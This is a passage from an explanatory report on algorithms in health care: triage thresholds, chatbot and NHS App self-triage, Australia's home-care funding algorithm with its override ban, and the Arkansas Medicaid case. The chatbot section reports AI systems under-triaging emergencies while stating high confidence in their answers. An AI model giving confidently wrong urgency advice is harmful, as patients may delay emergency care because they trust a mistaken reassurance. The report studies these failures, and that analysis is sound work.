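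A difference in prevalence can cause this kind of error. If critical illness is half as common at the new hospital but ill patients look the same, a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to a true risk of about 1%. To keep the original cost ratio, staff would have to raise the threshold on the screen to about 3.9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the ability to adjust for a new prevalence or cost ratio an "immensely useful property" of calibrated models. The correction is harder if the hospitals also differ in how they measure vital signs or record past illnesses. The new hospital then has to compare predictions with outcomes among its own patients.

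Calibration can also differ between groups in the same hospital. Ashour and colleagues warn that this changes the effective threshold for each group, even when the overall AUC is high. If a model's scores are half the true risk for patients whose earlier illnesses were never diagnosed, those patients must be about twice as likely as others to be critically ill to reach the same category.

### When the beds are full

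The threshold rule considers one patient at a time, but in a full department, escalating one patient takes resources from others. Suppose one monitored bay is free and two patients have risks of 3% and 8%, both above a 2% threshold. If the patient at 3% arrived first and gets the bay, the patient at 8% has to wait.

In this example, a needless escalation counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50. For simplicity, waiting for the bay is treated as being as harmful as a miss. Escalating the first patient prevents an expected harm of 0.03 × 50, or 1.5, but causes the second an expected harm of 0.08 × 50, or 4. The escalation therefore follows the rule but does more harm than good. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about long waiting lists, where false positives are more harmful because they delay treatment for people who need it.

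A department can respond by raising the threshold until it has space for all the flagged patients. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) uses a threshold this way to build a resource limit into a cost-sensitive model. At 200 visits a day, the model in the worked example would flag 23 patients. If the department can take only 15 promptly, it might set the threshold so that the 15 at highest risk go first. A patient's category then depends on who else is waiting, so someone with a 4% risk might get a bay on a quiet morning but not on a Saturday night.

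Ranking is enough to fill a fixed number of places, so AUC is more informative here than it is for an ordinary threshold. But a ranking cannot show whether 15 places are enough. Suppose the available beds force the department to use a threshold of 10%, while its staff still believe that a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. The staff would then have escalated every patient with a risk between 2% and 10% if they had room. Managers can measure the shortage by counting these patients, but may come to regard them as low-risk if they simply change the threshold to 10%.

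### The uncertain band

A single threshold forces a decision on every patient, including those close to the line. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises cost-sensitive models for this and argues for letting the software abstain when a case is too uncertain. In triage, the department would set two thresholds. Patients above the upper one would go to the urgent category, those below the lower one would join the ordinary queue, and a senior clinician would review those in between.

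The threshold rule extends to this case: a review is worthwhile if its loss is less than the expected loss of the better automatic choice. Suppose a miss has a loss of 50, a needless escalation 1, and a review that always gives the right answer 0.5. Review is then worthwhile for risks between 1%, where leaving the patient in the queue has an expected loss of 0.5, and 50%, where escalating has the same expected loss. This band extends much further above the original 2% threshold than below it, and would be narrower if the reviewer made mistakes.

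Staff time may limit the band further. Suppose the department in the worked example sends 1,000 of its 10,000 patients to a senior clinician for review. The single threshold would have flagged 650 of these patients, including 30 who are critically ill. It would not have flagged the other 350, including 10 who are critically ill. The clinician recognises 32 of the 40 critically ill patients and needlessly escalates 96 of the other 960.

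| | Single threshold | With a band |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients missed | 30 | 28 |
| False alarms | 980 | 456 |
| Senior reviews | 0 | 1,000 |

The band prevents only two misses but removes 524 false alarms. At six minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours of senior doctors' time, or two hours a day if the department sees 200 patients a day. The reviews therefore take about 11 minutes for each false alarm avoided, which is worthwhile if a needless escalation takes more staff time than that. But on a night with one senior doctor, that doctor has two fewer hours for patients already in the bays, and the patients under review wait longer for a decision.

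These figures assume that the senior clinician judges each case independently of the score. They also don't show which errors are new. The clinician missed eight ill patients, and if those misses were spread evenly across the band, the single threshold would have escalated six of them.

Some patients need a measurement rather than a senior opinion. If nobody has checked the oxygen saturation of the man with chest pain, a rule could send his case back to the nurse because a vital sign is missing, and the nurse could resolve it in about a minute with a finger-clip sensor.

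## Triage tools that patients use themselves

A man with chest pain at home probably has no oxygen sensor, and there may be nobody to notice that he has turned grey. If he types "tight chest, probably indigestion" into a website, the software has only those words and his answers to its questions. He then decides for himself whether to follow the advice, and he may trust it too much.

### From symptoms to advice

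People in England can describe their symptoms to several kinds of software, which differ in when a member of staff sees the case.

| Tool | What the patient enters | What sorts the case | Where staff come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online form at a general practice | A description of the problem | Staff, sometimes with an urgency level suggested by AI | Before the patient gets an answer |
| NHS 111 online | Answers to set questions | Fixed rules | Only in some cases, such as a call with a nurse |
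| AI triage tool in the NHS App | Answers to adaptive questions, and photos | AI of an unspecified kind | When the tool passes the case to the practice |
| General chatbot | Ordinary messages | A large language model | Only if the patient contacts a service |

NHS 111 is the national service for urgent advice, by phone or online. Its rules take people through their symptoms in a largely fixed order, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, a study protocol by Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (July 2026). When information is limited, the rules may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution, which adds to demand elsewhere.

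At a general practice, the patient or a receptionist fills in the form and a human decides what happens next. Some newer products combine machine learning with fixed rules to assess each request and suggest where it should go. Shaw and colleagues report that a human still reviews these suggestions, but the software has already sorted the cases by then. If it puts the man's "probably indigestion" among the routine requests, a receptionist who works through the urgent ones first may not open his until the afternoon.

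When patients use a chatbot for triage, no clinician checks its answer, and its stated confidence is a poor warning of errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot for a triage level and a confidence rating. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

Older symptom checkers vary widely too. Shaw and colleagues put their accuracy at roughly 48% to 90%. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency patients, found that Ada gave unsafe advice in 14% of cases, WebMD in 19%, ChatGPT 3.5 in 41% and ChatGPT 4.0 in 22%. In November 2025, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared NHS 111 online with ChatGPT and Gemini. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies. NHS 111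 missed one, an acute form of glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse instead. Both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection that NHS 111 classified correctly. Five emergencies are too few to rank the tools, but the nurse's call shows how a service can catch a software error.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to the public on 7 January 2026. One of its purposes is to recommend how urgently a user should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began an independent test two days after the launch, and *Nature Medicine* published their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, on 23 February.

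The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood results. They ran each of the 60 texts under 16 conditions, which were combinations of four details: the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had given false reassurance or false alarm, and whether something like insurance or transport made care hard to reach. They entered each of the 960 resulting prompts in a new conversation, asking ChatGPT Health to choose one of four triage levels, explain the choice and state its confidence.

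Three physicians who co-wrote the paper independently set the correct level for each text, using clinical guidelines and their own expertise. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). For half of the texts, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, which had only one correct level.

| Correct level | Texts | Responses | Correct | Too urgent or not urgent enough |
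|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

Press accounts have given both 48% and 52% for ChatGPT Health's handling of emergencies. It sent 31 of the 64 emergencies to the emergency department (48%) and under-triaged the other 33 (52%). The figures are easy to confuse because the abstract gives the 48% in a sentence about failures.

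The 64 responses cover only an asthma attack, in a man who has used his inhaler four times without relief, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32. In one asthma explanation, it listed the man's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that his breathing was failing, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

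The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. None of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged these cases. Adding them to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the 52% applies to the emergencies originally selected, not to emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

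When ChatGPT Health had only symptoms and history, it over-triaged patients who needed no care in 95.3% of responses, compared with 34.4% when it also had findings such as test results. For a man with a sore throat, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, but in none once the text included a negative test for streptococcus. People at home rarely have such results, so the higher figure is closer to their situation. The tool never recommended the emergency department for these patients, but even a needless appointment takes up a doctor's time.

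A comment from a relative or friend changed the advice mainly in borderline cases, where the share of shifted recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifts that followed a comment stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a racial difference. Its data were consistent with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than among white patients.

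The suicide alerts were less predictable. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis line. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man says he has thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the text contained only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. ChatGPT Health still advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. Across seven such scenarios in two versions each, the banner appeared for 4 of the 14 texts. It appeared for one text in six where the patient had a method in mind, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of one.

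### Objections to the test format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) in March that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said the product relies on follow-up questions and was available to only a limited number of people while work on its safety continued. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice excludes the hedged advice that might come up in an open conversation, but they consider their test lenient because real patients leave out symptoms that the texts included.

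Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 original texts in their basic form, in which the patient is a white man, friends make no comment and there is no barrier to care. They also had each text rewritten as a patient might put it, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency stayed the same. The models answered either with one of the four letters or in their own words, and two language models converted the free answers into letters.

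| Wording and answer | Correct on all 60 texts | Under-triage on the four emergency texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% overall on these basic versions and under-triaged one of the four emergency texts, so the newer models did about as well. Their under-triage rate tripled when they answered patients' messages freely.

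Much of that rise may come from the scale, which has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical free answer was that the patient should check his blood sugar and ketones at once, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not check them. This advice counted as under-triage. Because the researchers collected a new answer for each format, they cannot tell how much the models changed their advice and how much the conversion changed the score.

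The answer format doesn't always affect accuracy in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma text, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it answered freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially concluded that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

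The asthma case remained difficult in every format. When its text contained only symptoms, most answers from the newer models were less urgent than "emergency department now". Either these models share a dangerous fault or the reference answer is too strict. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients who were under-triaged in their test. The physician who audited the repeat considered a less urgent level defensible for a man who can still speak in full sentences. More runs with other models cannot settle this disagreement between doctors.

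The repeat test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues weakens the case for treating 52% as a general failure rate. It does not rule out that rate for ChatGPT Health, which they did not test. It also does not assess the suicide banner, which is part of the product rather than the underlying model.

About 60% of the free answers in the repeat made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. Such conditional advice is often medically sound, but it works only if the patient measures his ketones, understands the reading and acts on it.

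### What people achieve with a chatbot

Tests on written cases don't involve patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose a course of action, such as calling their general practitioner (GP). Some used one of three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used any other source they liked, such as an internet search.

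Bean and colleagues note that language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But participants who used them identified a relevant condition in only about a third of cases and the right action in less than 44%. They did no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

Members of the public have to decide which facts to mention and what to do with the reply, whereas an exam question supplies the relevant facts and asks for an answer. This is one likely reason for the gap between the models' knowledge and what people achieved with them.

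Information can be lost both from patient to chatbot and from chatbot to patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing this study, point out that people under-report their symptoms and misapply advice even when it is correct. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models also contributed to the problem, because they tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. For example, the 61-year-old woman in the earlier table is having a heart attack without chest pain. If she writes only that she feels tired and sick, the chatbot may list flu, a stomach upset and a heart problem. She then has to choose between them, although she went to the chatbot because she could not do that herself.

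Over-trust is therefore only part of the problem, because a participant who left out a key symptom could make the wrong decision even with little trust in the chatbot. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. Newer models may produce better questions, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only the first reply, so their results cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

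### AI triage in the English NHS

An undated article reposted by Patient Safety Learning cites an NHS figure that 99% of GP surgeries in England have online forms for patients. Patients who send a form receive a call or message the same day, with an appointment or a referral elsewhere, for example to a pharmacy. The forms are convenient for many people, but Shaw and colleagues warn that poor digital skills, language barriers, disability and unstable internet access prevent others from using them. Even confident users encounter forms that time out or follow an illogical order.

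NHS England now plans to offer an AI triage tool through the NHS App to more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and to all users of the App by April 2028, according to its announcement of 3 July 2026, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The expansion will begin in London, as HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reported later that month. The tool either directs patients to a service, which may be a pharmacy or self-care advice, or gives clinicians a summary to help them prioritise the case. Patients who accept self-care advice may never reach a clinician, and the announcement mentions no check on that route. Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways.

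NHS England's main evidence is a pilot at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where it says the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while satisfaction held steady. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI*, a newsletter post critical of the claim, quotes the NHS England press office's explanation of the calculation. Analysts compared monthly averages from the practice's phone system for December 2024 to April 2025, before the tool was introduced, with those for the same months a year later. Such a comparison at one practice cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes during the year. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* (July 2026) reported that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had moved from the phone to the App, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

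A shorter queue is useful, but it does not show that triage is safe, because the queue would shorten just as much if the tool wrongly sent a man with chest pain to a pharmacy. An earlier evaluation also emphasised waiting times. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* reports that "autonomous" triage at one practice, between October 2023 and February 2024, cut the wait for pre-bookable appointments from 11 days to 3. To judge safety, the NHS would also need to know what happened to the people the software rated as less urgent.

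Better information may be part of the remedy. Urgent-care triage currently has no access to a patient's medical record, so two people with the same symptoms may get the same advice even if one has a serious heart condition. A team at the University of Oxford, in partnership with the software company Visiba Group, has £709,630 of public funding to test a system that adds the record.

A broader evaluation is under way at DECIDE, a centre run by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe. The protocol by Shaw and colleagues covers first contact with the NHS, mainly in general practice, and sets out six questions:

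- What counts as AI triage, and why is interest in it growing?
- Which products and suppliers exist, and what is likely to come next?
- How do services use these tools, how well do they work, and who monitors them?
- What would good AI triage look like to patients, staff, suppliers and policymakers?
- How could it work within the NHS App without adding to inequality or creating new risks?
- What kind of evaluation would help a service decide whether to adopt a tool, keep it or stop using it?

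The researchers will review the literature, interview patients and staff, accompany practice staff as they handle requests, and hold workshops. These methods can show how receptionists treat requests that the software has marked as routine, and which patients give up on the form, but they will not produce an under-triage rate for the NHS App. The team expects to finish by the end of January 2027, about halfway through the 12 months in which NHS England plans to extend the tool to its first 200,000 patients.

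## Algorithms that set home-care entitlements

Support at Home, Australia's national home-care programme for older people, began on 1 November 2025. One algorithm uses the visiting assessor's answers to set each applicant's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. Neither the applicant nor the assessor can override the software's result. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), calls the funding calculation a "rules-based algorithm", so it belongs with fixed scoring rules rather than machine learning.

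### From the assessor's visit to a budget

The 82-year-old woman who has had a fall must first wait for a visit. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospital was 53.5 days.

The assessor completes the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about daily tasks, memory, mood, health and the help that family or friends provide. Some answers lead to one of the tool's 11 longer clinical scales, such as one for depression. The algorithms then produce their results, and an official called an assessment delegate issues the decision. The woman receives a notice with her funding level, her quarterly budget and a summary of her needs (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2025).

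The Aged Care Rules 2025, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), set the level from three results:

- The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48. A higher score means that she can do more for herself.
- The needs met score runs from 0 to 36. A higher score means that the help she already has covers more of what she needs.
- Compounding factors are complications that the two scores do not capture. They come from questions about cognition and medication, social life, continence, carers, psychological state, and physical health and frailty. They affect the level only if they are "significant".

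The table shows how these combine. The yearly budgets applied from November 2025 and come from *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide by Mable, a company that sells care services. CHSP is the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which offers more basic help.

| Functional independence | Needs met | Without significant compounding factors | With significant compounding factors |
|---|---|---|---|
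| 42–48 | Any score | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | Level 1 ($10,731) |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1 ($10,731) | Level 2 ($16,034) |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2 ($16,034) | Level 3 ($21,966) |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3 ($21,966) | Level 4 ($29,696) |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4 ($29,696) | Level 5 ($39,697) |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5 ($39,697) | Level 6 ($48,114) |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6 ($48,114) | Level 7 ($58,148) |
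| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7 ($58,148) | Level 8 ($78,106) |

Suppose the woman scores 29 for independence and 26 for needs met, and has no significant compounding factors. She gets level 4, or about $29,700 a year. One more point for independence, perhaps because the assessor visited on one of her good days, would put her at level 2 with about $16,000 a year, 46% less.

Help from other people also lowers the level. If a neighbour starts doing her shopping and her needs-met score rises to 28, she drops to level 3 and gets about $7,700 less. That is reasonable while the neighbour keeps helping, but if he stops, she needs a reassessment to get the money back.

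Significant compounding factors can move a person from level 4 to level 5, which adds about $10,000 a year, but the Rules give no cut-off for "significant". In an internal email of October 2025, later released under freedom-of-information law, an official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that this part of the calculation consists of regression equations, which the Rules leave out. Developers normally fit the weights in such equations to data. This part may therefore be more like a simple statistical model than a rule that experts wrote by hand, even though the same answers always give the same level.

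The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed the release but was not yet sure whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### Priority and the queue for places

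A person who has been assigned a funding level does not receive the funded care until the government allocates them a place. Their priority depends on points: five or more make a case urgent, four high, two or three medium, and one or none standard. Living alone, having a cognitive impairment and being an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person each add a point, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists further circumstances. Someone whose only point is for living alone has standard priority, but would move to medium if the assessment also recorded a cognitive impairment.

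The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *final draft of the new aged care rules* (2025) gives each priority category a target wait and has officials count the people in it who have waited at least that long. When places are short, each category gets a share proportional to its number of overdue people, so urgent cases do not automatically go first. For example, if 400 people are overdue and 100 places are available, the 40 urgent cases among them get 10 places and the 200 standard cases get 50. Within each category, the person who has waited longest comes first.

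The benefit of a higher priority depends on how short its target wait is. The draft requires officials to aim for an average wait of three months or less from November 2027.

Giving someone the wrong priority can do as much damage as giving them the wrong funding level. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease. She faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. By the end of that wait, her condition could be quite different from what the assessor recorded.

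### The 2023 pilot and Taylor Fry's review

In 2021, a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing two existing programmes with a single assessment process. The department developed the IAT in response and launched a three-month pilot in April 2023, mainly to collect data for refining the funding classification. The pilot produced 22,002 assessments.

The department then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were fit for this use. Taylor Fry's review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released, found that assessors had completed each of the clinical scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in older people in fewer than 3% of cases. Most participants probably did not meet the criteria for using these scales, so the low figure does not by itself show poor work by the assessors. But each scale had results from no more than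 about 660 people, and continence and psychological state are both now compounding factors.

Assessors used cognition tests so rarely in the first half of the pilot that the department sent a reminder.

Taylor Fry judged the data mainly for use in a classification that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining the funding. It considered it "prudent" to run such a system for a period without direct funding consequences, similar to a silent trial in a hospital. It did not analyse the models that the department built from the data, and its scope excluded whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. In forming its opinion, it considered it important that a person might still make the final decision, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

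The department removed that person's discretion in November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision had been made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

The department has since defended the system, telling the Ombudsman that, besides the pilot, more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the funding algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays an account in *The Guardian*, adds that he found no meaningful consultation on the current model.

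Even 200,000 assessments of the current version could show only how many people fall into each score band and what assessors recommended for them. Finding out whether the woman can live safely on a level 4 budget would require data on what care she needed and what happened to her afterwards. Taylor Fry noted that the department was still working out how recommended services should translate into funding. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the related criticism that an assessment is useful only if it predicts the services people need, and reports that an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it.

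### The instruction not to override

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing changed the assessors' manual just before the new programme began. An announcement it drafted in October 2025 instructed assessors not to use the override function to change an ongoing home-support level, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in a nursing home. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department wrote that when an assessor plans to recommend ongoing home support, the tool's result "must be accepted".

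The department explained that the Rules tie each level to its score bands and do not allow a delegate to approve a different level. An assessor who disagreed with the level therefore could not get it changed by persuading the delegate.

The override button stayed on the screen because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases. Anyone who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and take up improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. This might put pressure on assessors, but a wrong level stands mainly because they have no authority to change it outside the permitted cases.

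The Rules require assessors to agree with the tool, so an assessor may have compared the level with the woman's situation, concluded that it was wrong and submitted it anyway. Submitting a level that the assessor recognises as wrong is not automation bias. Some assessors may also trust the tool too much, but the department can no longer learn this from their agreement with it.

The ban on overrides also removed a source of information. If assessors had repeatedly raised the level for people with Parkinson's disease, for example, the pattern would have pointed to a possible fault in the score bands. Without overrides, the department depends more on complaints, which come only from people who know they can complain and have the energy to do it.

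In February 2026 Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Assessors do still control the answers to the questionnaire, but the dispute is about the level the algorithm assigns from those answers. If one point separates level 2 from level 4, an assessor who thinks level 2 is unsafe may be tempted to score a borderline task more severely. The client would get the money, but the problem would not show in the department's data, and a similar client with a stricter assessor would get less.

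The department offers two other ways to fix a decision. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days if the assessment contains an error, and the client can ask in writing for a review within 28 days of receiving the notice. Both work better for correcting a wrong answer than for fixing a poorly set score band, because a new decision must still meet the same criteria.

### Complaints, reviews and inquiries

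Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review rose nearly sixfold. The rise alone does not show how many of the contested decisions were wrong.

The government at first kept the override out of its response. In June 2026 Health Minister Mark Butler announced a three-month review of the IAT, but Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that human oversight was not among its subjects. The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, then proposed a law to restore the override. Aged Care Insite lists the bill's three changes:

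- Qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed that the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority.
- Decision notices would have to be more transparent.
- Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could have a backdated reassessment.

By early July the Senate had passed the bill, although the governing Labor Party voted against it, but the House of Representatives also had to pass it before it could become law. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had promised human oversight of contested decisions under a scheme of the government's own.

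The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

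Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. The official who wrote the internal email of October 2025 had concluded that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible because someone who has the equations can follow each step, which is not true of a large neural network, but an assessor or client who has never seen them cannot.

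EconoTimes reports that the department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman reportedly did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. His report is strong evidence about the law, the explanations and the supervision, but it can't show whether the cases in the complaints are rare or typical.

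A Senate committee reached a harsher conclusion in an interim report the following month. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care and called for immediate legislation to let assessors override it. This brief news item gives no figures separating delays caused by scoring from those caused by a shortage of places.

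### Arkansas, 2016 to 2018

The US state of Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier. In 2016 it began using an algorithm to set weekly hours of home care under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (*The Verge*, 2018), Colin Lecher reported that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

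Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and two coding errors emerged. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems with diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which led to wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly reductions in their care hours.

The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The following year, a trial judge struck down the rule behind it because the state had not properly notified the public. Because the plaintiffs won on procedural grounds, the courts did not have to decide how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should get. The state later replaced the system.

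Nobody has shown that the Australian calculation contains coding errors like these, but the Arkansas case suggests why publishing the equations matters. A nurse in Arkansas could see that a client's hours were too low, but she could not tell from the result whether the formula was too strict or had been programmed incorrectly. An override would have helped the client in either case, but finding a programming error required access to the calculation.

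### The argument between consistency and discretion

The department argues that money is limited and that a standard calculation distributes support consistently and equitably, so that people with similar needs get the same funding. Under the old arrangement, the woman's budget could depend partly on which assessor came to her house. Professional judgement varies, as it did among the senior emergency physicians in Lille. An assessor with discretion might also give more to families who argue well.

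The Senate's bill allows assessors to override a result only when they think it is too low. Some overrides would correct errors and others would reflect generosity, but all would raise someone's funding or priority. If the number of places and the total budget stayed the same, other people would wait longer. This harm would be hard to see because nobody would know who lost a place as a result.

Consistency does not make a calculation fair if it always places people with a certain illness one level too low. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared a question-and-answer sheet to accompany its talking points. The answer to a question about hardship and other individual circumstances lists only the three layers of the calculation. The answer on overrides for First Nations people was no, with advice to consider using culturally appropriate tools within the assessment. If those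 tools miss something important about a client, the assessor cannot correct the level afterwards.

The algorithm's results are also only as consistent as the answers assessors record. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced its contractors' quality checks or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Two similar clients may get different scores because one assessor was poorly qualified, so the algorithm does not guarantee equal treatment. But an override by that same assessor would not be reliable either. Restoring discretion would work much better if the department first checked that assessors were qualified.

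The government will allow assessors to refer some complex cases to the department, and expects this review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Ombudsman doubts that referral is enough. *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (The Weekly Times, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026, the day after the Ombudsman's report, Rae accepted that the system "is not always getting it" right but declined to adopt a broad override.

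Referral has one advantage over giving every assessor discretion, because a single office can apply the same standard to unusual cases across the country. Its value depends on how many cases qualify and how quickly the office decides. If the woman's level gives her too little help to bathe safely and the office takes three months to correct it, she goes without enough help for those three months. If the office accepts only exceptional cases, referral also does little for someone with an ordinary case who was given the wrong level, such as level 2 instead of level 4.

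The government has also announced an independent review of both the funding and the priority calculations, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The Ombudsman wants an independent clinical evaluation. It could test both sides' concerns by having two qualified clinicians separately assess the same sample of clients without seeing the algorithm's level. Differences between their assessments would show how much inconsistency a return to discretion might bring. Cases where the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the algorithm would give the first estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong.

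## Algorithms in insurers' coverage decisions

Unlike Australian home-care assessors, who have no authority to change a level, staff at American health insurers have authority over coverage, and a clinician must sign any refusal on medical grounds. In three recent disputes, critics claim that software effectively made the decision anyway. This can happen even if staff don't trust the software, because they may follow it to meet a target, get through their cases or protect their employer's income.

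### Approval before and during care

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient has it. In continued-stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for a patient who is already in a facility. Insurers also check coverage after treatment, when they receive the bill.

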